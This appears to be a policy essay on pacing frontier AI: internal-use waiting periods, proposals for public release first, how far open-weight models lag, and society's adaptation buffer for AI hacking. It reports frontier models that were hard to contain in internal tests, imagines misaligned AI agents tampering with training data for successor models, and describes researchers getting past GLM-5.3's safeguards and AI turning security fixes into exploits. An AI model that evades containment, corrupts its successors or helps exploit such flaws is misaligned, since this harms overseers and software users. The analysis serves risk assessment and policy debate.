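Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay before release to get longer. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance AI research, including building classifiers, designing products and doing legal review. Each release might also provoke the public or the government, especially once new models start to replace whole jobs. According to a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which Patel cites, Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. A company that uses its own models this much loses less by keeping its best one to itself.

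In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. It also reported that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think this is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The account relies on insiders, and much of the problem is that outsiders can't judge how large the gap is between internal and public models.

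*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a release can make things worse unless the developer also slows development and internal use. An AI that automates research shapes the goals of its successors, so the important mistake may already have happened by the time a company considers releasing one of them. Meanwhile, the public and outside safety researchers are still working with an older model. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. That seems too confident for the spring of 2026, when defenders were still finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The essay's wider point still holds, because restricting outside access did not limit how Anthropic's own staff used the model.

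### Waiting periods

Amodei has started to address internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

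Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. The first two columns of results below come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model. The estimates assume that developers keep to the waiting periods throughout the takeoff.

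| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The six-week pause in pretraining has a much smaller effect. In Lifland's modelling, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Smaller-scale research at the company continues during the pause.

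Waiting periods gain little for a similar reason, since researchers go on working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, then

time lost per model = waiting period × (1 − 1/s)

If each new model lets the developer work s times as fast as the previous one, a 60-day wait before using it delays the developer by 12 days when s is 1.25 and by 30 days when s is 2. When progress is continuous, the small steps between models make the current system a good guide to the next one, but also a good substitute for it, so a ban on using the newest model barely slows anyone down.

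Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He likens it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Even if all work stopped during each wait, the delays would add up to only 84 days over six more generations. Lifland is less critical and sees value in practising the method, but thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement.

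The length of a wait also limits what anyone can learn during it. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip, so a 14-day wait would have ended long before anyone knew about it, and a 60-day wait would have ended at about the same time. Amodei's rule limits only the company's use of a model for capabilities research, so its staff can study the model for safety from the first day. But while general release is on hold, they may be almost the only people studying it.

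### Ninety days in public first

Patel wants to change that with a rule that no developer may use a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Developers could still take as long as they needed to prepare safeguards before release, and the released model could refuse to do advanced AI research.

His main argument is that a company should take the risk of releasing a model to the public before the risk of using it to develop new AI. A jailbreak by a member of the public could do serious harm, but a misaligned AI that builds its successor could corrupt every later model. If a company's monitoring can't catch a user who is designing a weapon, it probably can't catch a large group of AI agents tampering with training data. He compares a company that thinks its model is too dangerous for the public, but uses it to develop new AI, to someone who won't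 take a dangerous dog to the park but leaves it at home with the baby. He also expects public use to alert governments and to keep one company from gaining too much power.

Anthropic's staff had Mythos from February. The proposal would have prevented them from using it for AI research until early September if the 90 days ran from Fable's launch on 9 June, or later if the suspension did not count towards the 90 days. This delay is far longer than Amodei's 60 to 90 days after training, and it would give companies a strong reason to release models promptly.

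Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands why Patel proposed the rule but fears that its incentives would be too perverse. A company racing a rival might, for instance, release a model before its safeguards were ready so that the ninety days of public access began sooner, or set a price so high that hardly anyone used it. Ninety days of access provide very little experience if only a few hundred people can afford the model, so the rule would need to account for how much the model is used as well as how long it is available.

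*Beware delaying public deployment* favours releasing models close to automating AI research to the public before using them for internal research, but it describes two drawbacks that apply equally to Patel's plan. Holding back models that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the danger in the short term. Public release also helps rivals, who can use the models for their own research or distil them, and the essay says this may be the biggest drawback. Patel's answer is to let the public version refuse such work, which would help only as far as the refusals hold.

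It would also weaken the test. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) mostly agrees with Patel but doubts that a period of public use without incident would show that a model is safe to build its successor. The public version of Fable, for example, had classifiers that passed cybersecurity and most biology requests to an older model, and under Patel's plan the next public version might refuse AI research as well. Three months of public use would then reveal a great deal about the safeguards and the model's behaviour in ordinary work. But the company's researchers would be using the model without some of those safeguards for AI research, which nobody outside the company would have seen it do.

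## Whether society adapts before powerful AI becomes cheap

Developers can repair their own models, but they can't replace a hospital's old software, retrain its staff or pass a law. People outside the AI companies have to do that work, and extra time helps them only if they know what is coming and start early enough.

### Why the leaders meet dangers first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why somebody usually can see a danger coming. They start from the falling cost of training. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write the relation between money and results as

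performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts dollars into computing power and f_a converts computing power into performance. Cheaper chips improve the first function and better algorithms improve the second. This has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less and more people can reach it. It also has a performance effect, because a given budget buys more, and the biggest spenders move on to abilities that no AI has had before.

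Suppose a dangerous ability would cost $10 billion to train in year 0, and the cost falls tenfold a year. The figures are invented.

| Developer | Training budget | Reaches the ability in |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $1 billion | Year 1 |
| Ordinary company | $10 million | Year 3 |
| Group of hobbyists | $100,000 | Year 5 |

By year 3, the laboratory's budget buys 100 times the training that the ability needs, so it should have a much stronger model to defend against the company's. The warning time between any two of these developers is

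years = log(larger budget ÷ smaller budget) ÷ log(factor by which the training cost falls each year)

This is the formula for the expensive period, with budgets in place of prices. If the laboratory spent $10 billion, it would reach the ability in year 0, and everyone else would get an extra year of warning. If costs fell a hundredfold a year, the company would reach the ability one year after the laboratory instead of two, so there would be a year less warning.

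The simple model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, and that people can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading developers raise their spending faster than others and keep their best algorithms secret, which lengthens their lead. But if any developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it. In the example, the hobbyists would then get the ability in year 3 instead of year 5, and nobody could reverse the release.

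A lead is also less useful if the leader doesn't notice what its model can do, or if a stronger model can't defend against a weaker one. In cybersecurity, a strong model can find security flaws before a weaker model exploits them, but in biology, even a very capable model may not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this warning time an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and can strengthen defences against it. Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely.

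Toner objects that a policy can target either the frontier or a fixed level of capability. Reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive, so a government targeting it might need to watch only a few enormous data centres. But any fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time, so keeping it scarce would mean watching more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land has to be under surveillance.

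*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a related distinction between changing what AI can do and changing the society that has to live with it, and uses "resilience" for the capacity to adapt. Toner's examples of adaptation include helping power and water companies rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She stresses that she is not an expert in these fields and that the list is only a sketch. Most of these measures don't require AI.

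The buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had already started. There are therefore two ways to lengthen a buffer: developers can delay open releases, or researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. Whether it is long enough depends on the defence:

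time to spare = length of the buffer − time the defence takes

If a water company needs eighteen months to replace vulnerable equipment and the buffer lasts six, attackers have a year to use the new capability against the old equipment. Toner doesn't promise that society will adapt in time, and she thinks our chances are poor if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She limits her argument to misuse because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines smarter than they are.

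### How far open-weight models lag

The best available measure of the buffer is the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model's score on the day its weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. Other major releases had lagged by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Amazon's Ergo).

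On 3 December Raschka put Kimi 93 days behind, a gap that had grown only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The gap on the day of release matters more to defenders, because that was how long they had before anyone could download the model.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Estimates for hacking are mostly longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap it estimated in July has broadly held.

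| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these are much shorter than the two to four years that a capability might take to become 100 times cheaper. But when the lag ends and people can download a model, they may not be able to afford to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, which fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. That is far more than a home computer has, so most individuals would have to rent machines. A government or a large criminal gang could easily pay for those, so society has less time to prepare for the most dangerous attackers than for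 others.

Defenders may also be able to get an earlier warning than the lag suggests, because the lag is measured from a closed model's public release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for 15 weeks before Fable 5's release. If a developer told defenders about a new ability as soon as it found one, they would have more time to prepare, even if no open release were delayed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

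Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of the model it was releasing. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it. The ability came from security material mixed in with ordinary programming data. Moonshot removed that material before the open release and measured the effect on an internal test, in which a model gets three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in widely used software into a working attack. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

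| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but erased only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made over K3. It also did little for the world as a whole, because DeepSeek's open-weight model, which is much cheaper to run than most of its rivals, scored higher on the same test. An attacker can choose whichever model works best, so one developer's restraint can't lengthen the buffer unless other developers show restraint too.

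Moonshot did not want an open-weight release to push AI hacking ability beyond what existing models could do. It justified releasing K3.1 Pro by stating that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that outsiders can't check the comparison because it is based on an internal test.

The AI Security Institute has since independently tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with defences. Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and neither completed the hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations on 9 June, so the buffer for this level of hacking lasted 148 days, more than twice Kimi's lag in general ability. The missing security data may explain part of the difference, but the two comparisons use different tests, and open-weight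 models without such cuts have lagged by similar amounts.

Defenders had some warning before June, because Mythos Preview had shown in April that a model could build sophisticated attacks by itself. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the first open-weight model with a comparable ability was GLM-5.3, not Kimi. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September and ranked it the strongest open-weight model.

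### What defenders did with the time

Defenders used the buffer mainly to look for vulnerabilities before attackers could. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in critical software. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Government testers on both sides of the Atlantic measured what open-weight models could do, which gives defenders a better idea of how long they have.

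Finding a vulnerability doesn't remove it, however. Programmers would have had to fix more than 80 a day to repair 10,000 in the roughly four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. Users then have to install the repairs, and a published repair reveals where the weakness was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from repairs to the Firefox browser and attack people who had not yet received them. The experiment was cheap, so the price would not have protected those users. Defenders who repair software faster therefore also need to deliver the repairs faster.

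The strain became visible in October, when so many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed that people in the industry spoke of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who has long written in favour of open models, took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. He expected the number of newly found vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. This evidence suggests that defenders used the buffer, but that it ended well before they had finished.

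### Whether institutions set the pace

Outside security, slow organisations might delay AI's effects far longer than its price does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this slower pace will determine when the transformation happens. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

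Medicine is Kapoor and colleagues' main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. If a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test, AI that makes discovery instant reduces the total from ten years to six. Doubling the speed of trials too would reduce it to three. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people usually stop thinking once they have identified the bottleneck, when they should be asking how to test drugs faster without making them less safe.

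They want to reform institutions for the same reason, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

The institutional view is more reassuring about jobs than about crime. A hospital may spend three years approving an AI system, training its doctors and rewriting its contracts, which gives its staff time to adjust. But a gang needs no approval to use AI to attack the hospital, and the hospital remains vulnerable if it is equally slow to replace its old computers.

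### Years of progress per calendar year

Ajeya Cotra worries that institutions will face far more change than they can absorb. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), she asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then measures takeoff by how many years' worth of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, those fields would make in each calendar year.

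People disagree widely about how much AI will speed up technological progress. Some expect AI that improves AI to become vastly superhuman within months, then produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. Others think the feedback loop also needs robots and factories, so the change will take years. Many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster, or think AI will merely prevent it from slowing down.

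Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law on a new technology. At the old pace of progress, the technology is three years more advanced when the law takes effect. If AI produces 10 years of progress per calendar year, the technology is 30 years more advanced by then, and if AI produces 100, it is 300 years more advanced. A legislature that copes well at the old pace could be useless at the fastest one, even if it works as quickly as before.

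Cotra would welcome a slowdown that gave people a year or two with the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200. Her fast case is so extreme that even with this slowdown, society would go through 50 to 100 years of progress each calendar year.

Kapoor and colleagues would answer that physical research needs experiments, permits and construction, and that clever AI doesn't remove these bottlenecks. They are probably right about activities a government can stop, such as selling an untested drug. But governments may remove the barriers if they fear a rival country will get ahead, and an AI outside human control wouldn't need permission. High running costs would hold back technical progress only until they fell.

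### What the adoption figures show

Nobody has yet automated all of science, so evidence about adoption comes from much weaker uses of AI. The clearest case for a bottleneck comes from programming. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

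A simple model shows how the two figures might fit together. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Then

increase in releases = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ 2.8)

where c is the share of the work that consists of coding. The result is 1.3 if c is about 36 per cent. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. The study can't show that this limit will last. AI may take over the reviewing and testing as well, and a company may also use faster coding to improve each release instead of releasing more often.

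Individuals are adopting AI faster than organisations are changing. Epoch AI reported in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This shows that price and unfamiliarity no longer keep many people from using AI almost every day. But someone who asks for recipes counts the same as someone who has handed over half of their job, so the increase is weak evidence of how much work has changed.

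US employment figures show no upheaval so far. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, although hiring stalled and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Goldman Sachs also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend.

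These figures can't isolate AI's effect. A company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, or stop hiring junior staff, which doesn't count as a layoff. Demand for data centres can hide job losses elsewhere, but only while construction continues. The figures do rule out a sudden, economy-wide replacement of workers by the end of 2026, though most people on both sides of the takeoff debate would have expected no such replacement by then.

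The same October issue also covers Epoch AI's finding that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Fable 5. That could mean that the defenders' head start worked, that attackers were slow to adopt the new models, or that victims had not yet discovered or reported the attacks. The data also end before Black October. At the end of that month, hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, though Lambert warns that the industry has always suffered large thefts and is a poor guide to whether AI is causing new harm. One summer without a rise in incidents is good news, but it is weak evidence about what will happen once thousands of attackers have learned to use a model like Kimi.

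### Who benefits from cheap AI

A fast fall in price also gives defenders and poorer people access to AI that they couldn't have afforded at launch. Moonshot argues that open models help security teams check old code that rarely gets reviewed. That could help a small hospital, which can't hire the experts who worked with Mythos Preview. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

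Cheap models have also stayed fairly close to expensive ones in performance. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna at its launch with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna scored higher on seven of ten tests of professional and agent work, at a fifth of the token price. But it scored only 41 per cent on recalling details from very long texts, against 82 per cent for GPT-5.5, so users who could afford only Luna still got a model that was weaker in an important way.

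*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the gap to narrow. It compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. It measures performance by loss, the error a model makes when predicting text. Loss falls more and more slowly as training compute grows. The paper's formula gives the following gaps.

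| Years | Leader's spending ÷ small developer's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |

After ten years the leader spends 340,000 times as much, but its advantage is less than half what it was in year 3. Both developers benefit from better chips and algorithms, and the leader's extra money buys smaller and smaller improvements.

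But loss measures how well a model imitates human text. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the result applies to AI that learns skills beyond those of people, or to direct competition, such as financial trading and lawsuits, where a small advantage can decide the outcome. A client whose AI lawyer is 1 per cent worse than the opponent's may lose the whole case.

Such advantages are worse while prices are high. If the best legal AI costs $10,000 an hour, a large company can use it against a tenant or a former employee who can't afford it. The company would keep winning easily during the two years society has to prepare. Scarce chips have a similar effect. Stewart cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5 at once, or 1.9 billion copies of a cheaper DeepSeek model. That is about one copy of the DeepSeek model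 for every four people in the world, but fewer than one copy of Fable for every hundred.

Between countries, the danger of a lead depends on how much technological progress it represents, which is how Cotra measures it. A five-month lead means little if technology advances at its old pace. If AI produces 100 years of progress per calendar year, the same lead amounts to about 42 years of weapons development. A longer buffer would then protect people from criminals but also give whoever controls the best AI more time to dominate everyone else. Governments that want the protection without the domination need some way to oversee the leading developers during the buffer. Pilz and colleagues suggest compulsory risk assessments and arrangements for sharing what the developers learn.

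### Waiting for visible harm

Society may also waste the extra time because nothing alarming happens during it. A politician who looked only at unemployment and cyber incidents in early October would have seen little reason to act. By then, Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for about six months, and anyone could have been running GLM-5.3 since August. The number of incidents might not start rising until after the buffer had ended.

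Toner's approach avoids this by starting work on defences when researchers can forecast a capability. Suppose they forecast one in January, open-weight models have it by October, and the first serious attack comes the following January. A defence that takes a year to build is ready for that attack if work starts at the forecast. Waiting until the attack to start would delay it by a year.

Some forecasts will be wrong, and a government that raises too many false alarms will find it harder to get money to act on the next forecast. The easiest measures to justify are those that would be worth having even if the forecast is wrong. Hospitals need up-to-date software whether or not AI makes hacking easier, and a stockpile of protective equipment is just as useful in a natural epidemic.
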